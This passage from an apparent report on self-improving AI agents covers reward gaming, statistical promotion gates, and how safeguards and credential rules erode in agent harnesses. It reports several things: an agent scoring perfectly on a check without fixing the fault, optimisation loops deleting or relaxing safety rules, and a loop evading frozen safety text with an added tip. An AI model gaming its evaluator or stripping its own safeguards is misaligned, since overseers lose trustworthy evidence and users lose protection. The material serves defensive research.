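The SEAL experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and passages from SQuAD, a standard set of reading-comprehension questions. Without any update, the model answered 32.7 per cent of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning on the raw passage raised this only to 33.5 per cent. Fine-tuning on self-edits raised it to 39.7 per cent when the model wrote them before SEAL training, and to 47.0 per cent when it wrote them after two rounds of that training. Notes written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3 per cent, a difference from 47.0 that is too small to separate them on 974 questions.

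In a second experiment, a smaller model chose its training settings from a menu to solve puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. After SEAL training, 72.5 per cent of its self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20 per cent before. But the researchers used only eight test puzzles, and had picked ones they knew were solvable with the right settings. The result shows, on a very small sample, that a model can learn to configure its own training.

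SEAL fine-tunes a copy of the model on a list of statements and then tests the finished weights, because nobody can tell from reading the statements how fine-tuning on them will change a model. Each trial takes 30 to 45 seconds, and one round of 750 trials took about six hours on two high-end graphics processors.

The reward determines which self-edits the model learns to imitate. It is still not a promotion gate, because it isn't used to judge whether a model in use should keep a particular update. This difference matters in the experiment on forgetting.

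### What the reward left out

Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on a series of passages, applying each update on top of the previous ones. After each update, they retested the model on all the passages it had already studied. Its performance on earlier passages gradually declined as updates accumulated, but it did not collapse. Researchers call this problem catastrophic forgetting and have known about it in neural networks since the 1980s.

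Nothing in the set-up discouraged it, because the reward covered only the passage at hand and the experiment had no step for refusing a harmful update. In the shop, an assistant trained this way might study a new returns policy on Monday and a new delivery policy on Tuesday, pass a test on each, and forget a little of the warranty rules both times. This resembles the chain of updates in which a test score rises while the true score falls, except that the experiment showed the loss in an actual language model.

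Zweiger and colleagues suggest reducing the reward when an update worsens performance on earlier tasks, or using training methods that limit how much an update can disturb existing knowledge. Either could reduce forgetting, but the reward penalty protects only the tasks it includes. A model can also lose behavior that was never a task, such as refusing certain requests, and the SEAL experiments did not test for this.

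### Keeping the judge out of reach

In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, one agent earned a perfect score on a check without fixing the fault the check was meant to detect, even though Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents. They report that this kind of gaming was more frequent when the code was visible.

The system being evaluated must not be able to alter the test or the evidence the test uses. The second condition is easier to miss. Suppose the shop's test counts a conversation as resolved whenever the assistant closes the ticket. A candidate that closes tickets early will score well, even if it cannot change the test program. The shop would do better to count customers who had to write in again, using records that the assistant cannot edit. For a coding agent, a separate program should log which tools the agent actually used, because the agent's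 own account of its work is part of what is being evaluated.

Seeing the evaluation's tests is a milder problem than altering the evaluation, but it also weakens the evidence. In the main experiments on SWE-bench, the o1 model that proposed improvements could see the benchmark's private tests and their results. The coding agent could not see them while solving tasks, but it was implementing advice from a model that had. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could have hard-coded the answers. They inspected the logs and modifications by hand and found no sign of this, and the gains on Polyglot make it unlikely to be the main explanation. Still, once a test has been used to design a candidate, it is no longer held out for that candidate, so a promotion gate would need fresh tasks.

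In its main experiment, SEAL kept the judge separate from the model being trained. The questions came with the SQuAD passages, and GPT-4.1 marked the model's answers against a reference. This limits the method to text that comes with questions, which most text does not. Zweiger and colleagues therefore suggest that the model could write its own questions while it still has the passage in context.

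This would make far more text usable, and the questions should be accurate because the model can refer to the passage as it writes them. But the same model would then write both the training material and the test questions, so it could earn its reward by making the questions easier. A frozen copy of an earlier model, or a different model, could write the questions instead. Either would keep most of the benefit without letting the model being trained write its own test.

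An evaluator can be wrong even when it is separate from the agent it scores. *AI Trains AI*, a blog post, describes a project that the software engineer Dan Austin released in July 2026, in which one model writes training plans for a smaller one and a hidden program scores the result. In an early version, a bug stopped the tool-use part of the score, worth 40 per cent of the reward, from ever registering. The reward curve rose anyway, although nobody had cheated and the agent had no access to the scorer. Austin discarded the trained models, repaired the evaluation and started again. This was expensive but probably the only safe response, since every version had learned from the faulty score.

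### What changed in 2026

The 2025 scores are out of date, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30.7 per cent on Polyglot is a poor guide to what such a search can achieve today. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) began with an agent that used a newer open model and already solved 50.8 per cent of Polyglot, and raised this to 93.3 per cent by changing only the code around the model. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule for keeping agents remains more relevant, and later systems have mostly adjusted it rather than replaced it.

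One adjustment, made in Wang and colleagues' Huxley-Gödel Machine, is to score an agent by pooling its successes and failures with those of all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves six tasks out of ten and its descendants solve nine out of 40, while agent B solves four out of ten and its descendants solve 26 out of 40. The Darwin Gödel Machine would score A higher. The pooled record is 15 out of 50 for A and 30 out of 50 for B, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose B as the parent of the next agent.

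This comes closer to the original Gödel machine, which also valued a rewrite for the later rewrites it made possible. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing an agent's true value as an ancestor would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system has only benchmark estimates of this value. The rule is also little use as a research-use gate, because evidence about an agent's descendants arrives after the agent has been allowed to produce them.

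Liu and colleagues keep the pooled score but change how agents decide what to edit. An agent can compare its own attempts at several tasks, or compare its failure with an attempt from another branch of the archive. The system also tests agents more often on tasks that some earlier agent has failed, which is a sensible way to find weaknesses. But scores on deliberately hard tasks are poor estimates of everyday performance, so a developer would want a separate test before promoting an agent.

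*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also lets the agent rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements, which the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed. The resulting agents built aids such as a lasting memory and a record of past performance, which helped on new kinds of task. Evaluation stayed fixed throughout. The method for choosing parent agents was also fixed in the main experiments, but a preliminary experiment let the system change it.

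*Hyperagents* argues that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to modify both its rule for choosing parents and its evaluator. The case for this is that any fixed part may limit the rest. A bad rule for choosing parents mostly wastes computing time, and the benchmark will show the lack of progress. But a bad change to the evaluator can go undetected, because the evaluator is what would have revealed it. The main distinction in Chen and colleagues' survey of recursive self-improvement is between systems that improve against a fixed external evaluator and systems that also change the criteria for improvement. Without a fixed evaluator, a developer cannot tell from a rising score alone whether the agent has improved or the test has become easier.

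## Testing whether a gain is real and what it removed

An evaluator that an agent cannot alter can still be wrong, because every test score contains some luck. Most self-improving systems keep a change if it scores higher than the version it would replace. This rule keeps lucky changes along with good ones. It also keeps higher-scoring changes regardless of what they removed.

### Why "accept if higher" promotes luck

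Suppose the shop's assistant truly resolves 70 per cent of conversations, and the gate tests it on 100 of them. The score will rarely be exactly 70. Its standard deviation is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046

or about 4.6 percentage points, so 66 and 74 are both ordinary results. Now suppose the training program produces 20 candidates, none of them any better or worse than the incumbent. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best candidate will therefore score about 8.6 points above its true rate, and an engineer will see an assistant that resolves 78 or 79 per cent of conversations. Since all 21 versions are equally good, the incumbent comes out on top only about one time in 21 (ignoring ties). On the other nights the shop would replace it and gain nothing.

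A significance test is stricter. At the usual 5 per cent level, a candidate passes only if a useless one would do as well less than one time in 20. That is reasonable protection against one useless candidate, but if the shop tests 50 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. At one candidate a night, the shop would test 50 in under two months.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in small open Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current one on a small set of questions. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 questions that the loop never used. When the loop selected on 16 questions, its final score was 13 to 20 points too high. With 256 questions, the excess fell to 1 to 5 points.

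The rewrites were also mostly bad. The first rewrite often helped, because the starting instruction was a single sentence, but only 4 to 39 per cent of later rewrites improved on the incumbent. Bad proposals make the problem worse, because a candidate that is truly one standard error worse than the incumbent still scores higher about 16 per cent of the time, and when it does, its measured lead averages half a standard error.

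Published tools have the same problem. GEPA, a program that improves prompts by analyzing failures, chooses prompts by their scores on a validation set that it reuses throughout a run. Hu and Tang gave it 16 validation questions and started it from its best earlier result. GEPA reported gains of 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

### Comparing versions on the same tasks

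Much of the noise in a score comes from which tasks are on the test. If the incumbent and the candidate are tested on different sets of 100 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 6.5 points. If they are tested on the same 100 tasks and disagree on only ten, the standard error falls to about 3.2 points. Tasks that both versions solve, or both fail, give no evidence of which is better. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it should win no more than half of the disagreements.

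The gate can use these results to compute its lower confidence bound on the gain. Gates that require such a bound predate language-model agents. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh described a reinforcement-learning method that uses part of its past data to choose a new policy and the rest to compute a lower bound on that policy's performance. The user sets the minimum performance and the acceptable chance of error. If the bound is below the minimum, the method returns no new policy, so it is default-off.

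Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, apply a paired test to agents that keep editing a document of instructions for their own work. Let w be the number of tasks that only the candidate solves, and ℓ the number that only the incumbent solves. SAGE treats each loss as λ times as important as a win, where λ is at least 1, and accepts an edit only if it meets three conditions:

- The discounted gain, w − λℓ, is positive.
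- The candidate's share of the disagreements is significantly above the break-even level, λ/(1 + λ).
- The edit breaks no more than a set fraction of the tasks that the incumbent solved.

With λ = 1, five wins and three losses are not enough, because eight coin flips give at least five heads about 36 per cent of the time. Eight wins and no losses are enough. With λ = 2, the gate would immediately reject the shop's earlier candidate, which fixed 30 conversations and lost 20, because 30 − 2 × 20 is negative.

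Wang and colleagues compared SAGE with "accept if higher" on five benchmarks and four models, giving both gates the same optimiser and budget. With the model DeepSeek-V4 on OfficeQA, a set of office-document questions, accepted edits broke 42.8 per cent of already-solved tasks under "accept if higher" and none under SAGE. The share was lower under SAGE in 19 of the 20 benchmark-model combinations and equal in the other. Final scores were higher under SAGE in all 20, by 8.7 points on average. Pairing alone, before the significance test, accounted for 6.2 of those points. The tables give no margins of error, so the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain.

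### Checking the result as often as one likes

An ordinary significance test is valid only if the engineer fixes the number of tasks in advance. If the engineer instead checks the result after every ten tasks and stops as soon as it is significant, the candidate gets many chances to pass, and with enough checks even one that is no better than the current model eventually will.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) avoids this by turning the comparison into a bet. The gate starts with one unit of imaginary money. Each time the two versions' results differ on a task, it stakes half of its money on the candidate, so a win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. The gate promotes the candidate if the money reaches 20 units and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

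If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bet is at best fair. Under Ville's inequality, a fair bet has at most a one in 20 chance of ever turning one unit into 20. This limit covers the whole sequence of bets, so the gate can check after every task and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

Because PACE allows stopping early, it requires more wins than an ordinary test of fixed length. It promotes a candidate after eight straight wins, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6, while an ordinary test planned for five disagreements would pass a candidate that won all five. One loss raises PACE's requirement to ten wins.

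The size of the stake matters too. After the shop candidate's 30 wins and 20 losses, the gate would have only 0.18 units left. More conversations at that ratio would probably not help, because every three wins and two losses shrink the money by about 16 per cent. If the gate staked a fifth of its money each time instead, it would reach 20 units after roughly 150 disagreements, or about 1,500 conversations.

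ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen models that edited their own prompts, using 40 questions to judge each edit and 120 fresh ones to check the decisions. The first experiment began with a harmful instruction in the prompt, so removing it was a known, large improvement. The "accept if higher" rule accepted about three edits per run, 30 to 42 per cent of which brought no gain on the fresh questions, while PACE accepted only the right edit. In the second experiment, no large gain was available and the model's answers varied at random. "Accept if higher" accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and the smallest model lost about five points of accuracy, while PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run.

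An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions did nearly as well in both experiments. Together with the SAGE results, this suggests that comparing versions on the same tasks gives most of the benefit. The betting test mainly reduces the number of evaluations needed. PACE also missed part of a smaller improvement, gaining 14 of the 18 points that removing the bad instruction was worth.

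### An error budget for an endless series

PACE limits the chance of error for each candidate separately, so the risk still builds up over 50 of them. One remedy is to fix a total error rate, α, for the whole life of the loop and give each test a share of it. The t-th test can use

α(t) = α × 6 / (π²t²)

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so the shares add up to at most α however long the loop runs. The chance of ever making a false promotion therefore cannot exceed α, whether or not the tests are independent.

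With α at 5 per cent, the first test may use about 3 per cent, the tenth 0.03 per cent and the fiftieth about 0.0012 per cent. Later tests are still practical to pass because strong evidence accumulates quickly. A candidate that wins every disagreement needs six wins to pass the first test and 17 to pass the fiftieth.

Candidates with mixed results need more data. Suppose each new candidate again wins 30 and loses 20 of every 500 conversations. To have an 80 per cent chance of passing an ordinary test at the 5 per cent level, it needs about 1,500 conversations, or about 6,400 for the fiftieth test in the series. The shop could collect 6,400 in two or three days, so it could keep the guarantee if it gave up nightly promotion.

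Every test uses a share of the error budget, even if the candidate is rejected, so if the shop tests 20 candidates in one night, it uses 20 shares. Dividing up the error rate does not correct for test conversations that the training program has already learned from, so each test still needs new conversations.

A strict budget will sometimes block real improvements. ZayxShawn tried a different method of controlling errors across many tests and found that, at a strict setting, it missed the large planted improvement.

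### Lenient search, strict promotion

Reliable individual decisions do not necessarily produce a better system at the end of a run. Hu and Tang fixed their hypotheses in advance and tested several acceptance rules, with eight runs in each of four settings. With 16 selection questions, a gate calibrated on earlier runs finished an average of 2.1 points below "accept if higher". Another gate, which chose a candidate on half the questions and confirmed it on the other half, finished 1.6 points below. Both differences could be due to chance. A standard paired test did clearly worse on one task, classifying questions by type, where it scored 7 points lower with one model and 12 points lower with another.

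They suggest that the "accept if higher" rule becomes stricter when a loop reuses its questions, because an incumbent that won partly by luck has an inflated score that later candidates must beat. But they did not isolate this cause, and drawing new questions every round did not raise the final gain in the one setting where they tried it. The decline in accuracy that ZayxShawn reported also did not reappear in their planned study.

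This conflicts with the SAGE results, possibly because the two differed in how much damage there was to prevent. SAGE helped most on benchmarks where the "accept if higher" rule broke many tasks that had already been solved. In some of Hu and Tang's loops, the first rewrite produced nearly all of the gain, which left less for a careful gate to protect.

The case for a separate test at the end is stronger. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. This removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, using about a tenth of the loop's evaluation budget. That error is still as large as many real gains, and Hu and Tang estimate that confirming a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions. These results support combining a loose search, like the Darwin Gödel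 Machine's, with a strict gate at the end, and saving fresh tasks for the few versions that a developer might promote.

A gain can also be real on the benchmark but absent elsewhere. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces a gate against this for agents that rewrite their own harness. The gate first runs the unchanged harness several times to measure how much its score varies by chance. It then rejects any new version that falls below the best score so far by more than that amount, so small losses cannot add up over successive versions. A version that uses more computing must score higher to be accepted. Before any test, a separate model reads each edit and rejects those that mention particular tasks or answers.

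Their ablation runs on office and legal work show the effect. The harness evolved on one legal benchmark, and Xia and colleagues then ran it unchanged on three others:

| Version | Score on the benchmark used for evolution | Average on three other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| Evolution without restrictions | 92.8 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
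| RRSI | 90.5 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

The harness with the highest score on the first benchmark had gained almost nothing on the others, so a developer who saw only the first benchmark's scores would have promoted the wrong one. The average on the other benchmarks fell to 41.0 when Xia and colleagues removed only the acceptance rules, and to 41.9 when they removed only the limits on what the agent could propose. The acceptance rules therefore account for only part of the benefit.

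RRSI also marks parts of the harness for deletion if recent edits to them have produced no measured gain. This keeps the harness small, but it could also mark a safety rule for deletion, because such a rule may never raise a score. More test data does not solve this, because it makes a measurement more precise without widening what it covers. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* gives the example of an automatic check on a robot's grasp, which can miss whatever the sensors do not detect. Further training can then reinforce the mistake.

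### When one safeguard hides the loss of another

Suppose the shop's assistant has two rules against refund fraud. It must check the customer's identity, and it may send money only to the card used for the purchase. A candidate drops the identity check. The shop tests it with fraudulent requests, and the second rule still stops them all. Skipping the check makes conversations slightly shorter and customers slightly happier, so the score rises. The gain is real and the shop finds no new harm in the test, but only one rule now protects it against refund fraud.

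So, Liu and Long (2026), in *Masked Erosion*, call such a change a masked deletion, because the remaining safeguard hides the effect of losing the other. They studied it in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which an agent does errands for a user. The agent's notes held login details, and in some tasks the details for the app it needed belonged to somebody else. Four safeguards discouraged it from using them:

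- Each note named its owner.
- The agent had to compare the noted login with the user's own.
- It had to check the account after logging in.
- A general rule told it never to act for another person.

They measured how often the agent misused a login under all 16 combinations of these safeguards. They called a combination protected if the rate was 5 per cent or less, and defined its margin as

m(T) = the fewest deletions from T that leave a misuse rate above 5 per cent

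where T is the set of safeguards in place. With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the owner's name or the login comparison was enough alone, while the other two safeguards only reduced misuse. The full set had a margin of 2. Deleting the login comparison changed almost nothing that anyone could observe, but it lowered the margin.

Masked deletions, which left the agent protected, added new misuse in about 1.6 per cent of the tasks containing a trap, compared with 42 per cent for deletions that left it unprotected. A typical test batch of 40 tasks, about four of them with a trap, would have shown any new harm from a masked deletion only about 6 per cent of the time. A much larger test might detect those rare cases, but it would still measure how the new version behaves with its remaining safeguards working, while the safety margin depends on what happens when one of them fails.

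### What the gates let through

So and colleagues ran 411 improvement loops under ten gate rules. In 393 of the loops, they deleted one randomly chosen safeguard per round and recorded whether the gate accepted the result. These are the outcomes for five of the gates in AppWorld, with six loops per gate. The last column shows how often the final versions misused a login when the researchers replaced DeepSeek with Qwen3-30B, a weaker model.

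| Gate | Accepts a new version if | Loops that lost protection | Average margin left | Misuse with the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept if higher | It solves more tasks | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Harm veto | It solves more tasks and does no new harm in the batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Large harm audit | It solves more tasks and also passes 120 extra runs on trap tasks | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
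| Ablation check | It solves more tasks and stays protected with any one safeguard removed | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| Paired test | Its gain is statistically significant | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

The "accept if higher" rule accepted 48 per cent of the proposed deletions of safeguards. The safeguards reduced the agent's performance in AppWorld only slightly, so most of these deletions scored higher by chance. The large harm audit kept every loop protected, but in five of its six final versions, one more deletion would have removed that protection.

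The paired test did best because it rejected almost everything, including a real improvement of 7.5 points, which it rejected 92 per cent of the time. Its protection also depends on the safeguards having little effect on task completion, as So and colleagues showed in a second simulation, OpsSim, where an agent cleared out old files and locks. A limit of three steps per task left the agent little time for safety checks. DeepSeek completed 30 per cent of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100 per cent with none.

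Deleting a safeguard now produced a real improvement on the gate's measure, which is what a good significance test detects. Across all experiments, the paired gate passed half of the deletions whose benefit was large enough to matter statistically, and only 3 per cent of the rest. In the three-step simulation, seven of 12 DeepSeek loops lost protection with this gate.

A larger test made this worse. So and colleagues set one safeguard to make the system fail 15 per cent of ordinary tasks. With 20 tasks per test, the paired gate kept the safeguard in all six loops, but with 40 it let all six lose it. Although more data normally makes a gate safer, the score here counted the tasks lost to the safeguard and not the protection it gave, so the larger test was better at detecting a gain from deleting it.

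In another 18 loops, So and colleagues asked a model to make the harness cheaper and let it rewrite the harness freely. The model weakened checks inside safeguards but seldom deleted a whole one. Of the ten edits to safety text that the gates accepted, seven relaxed a check.

### A change of model exposes the loss

In one AppWorld loop, three deletions in a row passed the harm veto. The final harness misused logins in 2.5 per cent of runs with DeepSeek and, with its text unchanged, in 57.5 per cent with Qwen3-30B.

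The weaker model relied mainly on the owner's name in each note. When that safeguard and at least one other remained, it misused logins in two of 200 runs. Without the owner's name, it misused them in 89 of 200. With DeepSeek, the login comparison had worked as well as the name, so the test results gave no reason to prefer either.

The size of this effect may not be typical. Qwen3-30B solved only about 5 per cent of the ordinary AppWorld tasks, so few developers would switch to it. With two stronger models, harness versions that had lost safeguards but were still protected when run with DeepSeek misused logins only about 2.5 percentage points more often than versions approved by the paired gate. The experiment by So and colleagues tested what can happen after a switch, not how often it does. Still, a company might well move a finished harness to a cheaper model without repeating its safety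 tests.

A model's own habits can also hide the effect of deleting an instruction. In a simulated retail service, So and colleagues removed the instruction to ask for confirmation before changing a customer's records. DeepSeek still asked before all 136 changes. The deletion would have passed a gate, but the shop would need the instruction again if it switched to a model without that habit.

An edit can also weaken protection without deleting any safety rules. So and colleagues ran GEPA three times on the AppWorld harness, and each time it kept the credential rules word for word. In two of the three, however, it rewrote the notes to tell the agent to log in with the stored details. DeepSeek followed the rules and ignored the new instruction, but Qwen3-30B misused logins in two of 40 runs with one rewritten harness and five of 40 with the other, against none of 80 with the original. This is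 a small case study, but it shows that comparing the safety text before and after an edit is not enough.

### Freezing safeguards and removing them on purpose

The simplest remedy is to freeze the safety text so that the loop can't edit it. When So and colleagues tried this in four of the loops with free rewriting, the final versions did no harm with DeepSeek, misused logins in 1.9 per cent of runs with the weaker model, and solved more ordinary tasks than those from any other gate in the same setting. But somebody has to know which text matters for safety, and the loop can work around the freeze. In one final version, the loop had added a tip outside the frozen text that advised against extra account checks.

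In the ablation check in the table, the gate removes each safeguard in turn before accepting a version and tests whether the agent stays protected without it. This is similar to mutation testing, in which software engineers deliberately damage a program to see whether its tests fail. The gate could also require every later version to remain safe when any one safeguard is removed.

This check would have caught the shop's deleted identity rule, because removing the card rule as well would have let the fraudulent requests through. However, it requires 30 extra runs for each safeguard, and it can preserve rules that lower success on ordinary tasks. In the three-step simulation, it kept every loop protected but lowered that success by 35 percentage points. Freezing only the most effective safeguard, the rule to ask an owner before deleting anything, also kept every loop protected and lowered success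 by 5 points. The ablation check also tests only whole safeguards, and it let the agent weaken the login comparison in all three loops with free rewriting.

So et al. recommend keeping critical safeguards out of the optimiser's reach and repeating the safety audit whenever the model changes. The second recommendation follows from their finding that a harness is protected only in combination with a particular model. Their evidence on how quickly safeguards disappear is weaker, because they planted most of the deletions themselves. They registered 177 predictions in advance, of which 113 held and 49 failed.

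### Recording refusals and failures

A gate can protect only what appears in its evidence, and a self-improving system tends to save its successes rather than its failures. In their survey of agent safety, Chen and colleagues warn that a system that selects updates without considering counterexamples may keep changes whose safety assumptions fail in a new setting. They also ask whether repeated selection changes the negative evidence available to later versions.

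The shop's nightly job has this weakness because it trains on conversations that ended well. When the assistant correctly refuses a fraudulent refund, the customer leaves angry and the conversation looks like a failure. If the job drops such conversations, the training data gradually loses its examples of the identity check working. If the tests come from the same pool, they lose those examples too, and removing the check appears to do no harm. The shop should therefore label correct refusals as successes and keep them in both the training and test data, along with real failures and cases where one safeguard stopped something that another had missed.

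Rejected candidates belong in the record too. Without them, nobody can tell how much of an error budget the loop has used, or whether a new candidate is an old one resubmitted. If a useless candidate has a 5 per cent chance of passing each test, it is more likely than not to pass at least once in 14 attempts. RRSI stores every edit it tests, along with the idea behind it, the code change, the effect on score and cost, and the verdict. The model that proposes edits reads this history to avoid repeating failed ideas.

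Showing the proposer past verdicts is useful during a search but risky at the promotion gate, because the proposer also learns from them what the gate rewards. The shop could let its training program read why earlier ideas failed on the practice conversations, but restrict access to the final test's per-conversation results to the gate and its named approver.

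## Software that ships with self-modification switched off

Separating the system that proposes changes from the system that judges them takes deliberate engineering, and several open-source projects have published designs for it. The most detailed account describes Antahkarana (Sanskrit for "inner instrument"), a runtime, the software that runs an AI agent and controls which of its proposed actions take effect. Soni, an AI architect, designed it, wrote its tests and reported the results in July 2026, and acknowledges that they are therefore self-graded.

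### Six standing rules

Every release of Antahkarana has to preserve six rules:

1. A model's proposal can become a real action by one route only, and that route needs a permit.
2. The system may make its own policy stricter by itself, but a looser policy needs a change that a person has merged.
3. Every decision, by a model or a person, goes into a log whose records are chained together, so altering one record breaks the chain.
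4. The controls work from fingerprints of content, so they need not store the private data itself.
5. Capabilities are opt-in and cost nothing until someone uses them.
6. The acceptance tests for a capability exist before the capability does.

A component called the control ring issues the permit in the first rule. It uses a risk score and the type of action to choose one of four verdicts: allow, notify, soft-block or hard-block. Only "allow" produces a permit, which can be used once, for one specific action. In the shop, the assistant could draft a $40 refund, but the payment service would not issue it without a permit for that refund. Soni tested this design with 432 malicious instructions aimed at a mid-sized language model and reports that none of them caused a real action.

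The sixth rule is to write tests before the feature, which reverses the usual order. Engineers who write tests afterward tend to test what the feature already does. Writing them first means the improving system has to meet a target it did not choose. Soni also requires each test to check a claim that a measurement could disprove, and reruns all earlier tests on every change. This keeps the target fixed, but the tests can still miss problems. OpenAI could have written all its tests for the GPT-4o update in advance and still had none for sycophancy.

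Under the opt-in rule, a program that imports the package loads the heavier components only when its code requests them, so unused features stay inactive. The rule is weaker than a default-off gate because it doesn't specify who may request a component, whereas the gate also requires a recorded authorisation.

### Stricter alone, looser with a person

Antahkarana's first form of self-improvement could change only its own policy. The improver writes each proposal in a format that can express a threshold or a blocked category, but not a change to the tests or the evaluator. A fixed procedure then compares the old and new rules to decide which is stricter, instead of relying on the improver's description. It reruns the attack tests, predicts how the change would affect past cases, and closes the proposal if the measured effect differs from the prediction. A stricter policy that passes takes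 effect automatically, while a looser one waits for a person to decide.

This asymmetry makes mistakes less harmful. The shop's assistant could lower its refund limit from $50 to $30 overnight, and if that was a mistake, some customers would have to wait for a member of staff. Mistakenly raising the limit could cost the shop money before anyone noticed.

Soni correctly argues that an unattended system of this kind can only become more cautious, but the steps can add up. A refund limit that falls after every suspicious request, and never rises without a meeting, will eventually reach zero. A stricter rule is also not always safer. If the assistant blocked refunds for a whole category of products, it might block them for one that the manufacturer had recalled.

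In Soni's demonstration, the system lowered the risk score threshold for notifying someone from 0.80 to 0.59. If risk scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of actions at or above the threshold would rise from 20 to 41 per cent. The stricter policy would then depend on people who had twice as many alerts to read.

The rule also applies only to the improver. According to Soni's *antahkarana* package page, the control ring loads its policy from a configuration file, so anyone who can edit that file can loosen the policy without a proposal.

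### Checking a small model of the system

Soni wanted stronger evidence for the permit rule than passing tests, so he wrote a simplified model of the control logic that covers verdicts, permits, actions and supervisor commands. A checker tries every possible event from the model's initial state, then from each new state it reaches, until it finds no more. It finds 291 states at the size Soni chose. In all of them, no action goes ahead without a valid permit, no agent acts after a supervisor has stopped it, and no permit works twice.

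A faulty checker might approve everything, so Soni also tests it on deliberately broken models, in which an action can skip the permit, a stopped agent can keep acting, or a permit can be reused. The checker found the shortest route to each fault, in four, eight and five steps respectively. If it stops finding them, the test suite fails. This precaution takes little effort, and any team with an automatic gate could copy it.

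Soni numbers the core invariants from 1 to 6 and reports that all six held, but the detailed results cover only those three properties, which do not include the rule about loosening policy.

A proof about a model covers the running code only as far as the two match. If a programmer added a debugging function that called the shop's payment service directly, the checker would still report 291 safe states, because the model contains no such function. To catch mismatches, Soni replays execution traces (step-by-step logs) through the model and stops the build if the model rejects one. The model accepted all of a million traces, but these were synthetic and made to be legal. The abstract of Soni's first version described them as recorded, while the main text described them as synthetic. The difference matters because legal synthetic traces show that the model accepts good behaviour, but they don't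 show that the code never misbehaves. Soni also made one illegal trace by hand, which the model rejected.

Soni also makes the larger claim that the core rules survived six further releases, while the test suite grew from 122 tests to 563. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because Soni reports 291 states both before and after those releases. If the model did not change, rerunning the checker had to give the same answer whatever the new code did. Soni wrote separate models for several new features, including one that requires permits for an agent's tool calls. He describes the result as an observation about past releases and does not guarantee it for later ones.

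The model leaves out the learned score that the control ring reads. If an attack gets a low score, the ring issues a valid permit and every proved property still holds. Soni's package page reports that, in a test on network traffic, the ring caught about 95 per cent of a family of attacks it had never trained on. Checking permits would not have found the other 5 per cent or so.

### The gate on self-improvement

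A later release lets the system change what it can do, not just its thresholds. Soni calls the conditions for adopting such a change invariants 38 to 42:

| Condition | What the gate requires | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Strict gain | A higher verified score and a pass on the attack tests; a tie is not enough | A candidate with a lucky score |
| Fixed criteria | The improver cannot edit the rules for acceptance | A candidate that exploits a flaw already in those rules |
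| Reversibility | A record of ancestry, and a way to undo the change in one step | Harm done before anyone undoes it |
| Fresh tests | Not all of the acceptance tests are stale | A candidate tuned to the old tests in a mixed set |
| Verified correctness | The score counts externally checked answers, not the model's confidence | A fault in the external check, or in behaviour it does not cover |

The checker tries all 72 inputs that can reach the gate and confirms that the gate never breaks these conditions. Soni again supplies a broken version for each condition, and the checker catches all five. For scale, three yes-or-no facts and two facts with three possible values make 72 combinations.

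The proof covers what the gate does with the facts it receives but cannot show that those facts are true. If a scoring bug like the one in Austin's project produced a false gain, this gate would apply its rule correctly and adopt the wrong candidate.

The first condition is also close to the "accept if higher" rule, with attack tests added. None of the five requires a confidence bound or limits how many candidates the loop may try. None requires a person's approval either, so once an operator has opted in, a candidate can go from proposal to use automatically.

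Soni also ran the loop on a small language model. The loop adopted a strategy that the system had proposed for itself, and accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20 to 70 per cent. In the same run, the gate rejected a planted candidate that raised only the model's confidence and another that lowered its accuracy. The loop adopted nothing on tasks that a capable model could already do.

The rejected confidence candidate is the most useful part of this result, because a gate that used the model's own estimate of its success would probably have accepted it. The rise in accuracy is harder to interpret because it comes from one run and Soni does not report the number of questions. Both percentages are multiples of ten, so the test could have had only ten questions, in which case five straight wins would not satisfy PACE's betting rule. On 100 questions, chance would be very unlikely to produce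 the same rise.

Soni adds that governance causes almost no delay, because the controls took 0.021 milliseconds per request, compared with about 270 for the model's answer. That time covers screening a request but not testing candidates, which accounted for most of the expense in the Darwin Gödel Machine's search.

### Separate switches for proposing and merging

knuckles-team's *Enabling Autonomous Evolution* documents a different design in agent-utilities, a package for running groups of AI agents. The code for self-improvement is already connected to the scheduler, but its main switches are set to false. An operator has to turn them on in the settings of a particular deployment. A change then goes through several stages:

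1. An hourly loop writes a proposal, without running code or promoting anything.
2. A validator checks the proposal's quality score, its structure, its latest regression result and any rule that forbids it.
3. A person decides whether to merge it, unless the operator has also turned on automatic merging.
4. With automatic merging on, a separate policy check can still block the merge. It fails closed, so a crash in the policy engine counts as a refusal.
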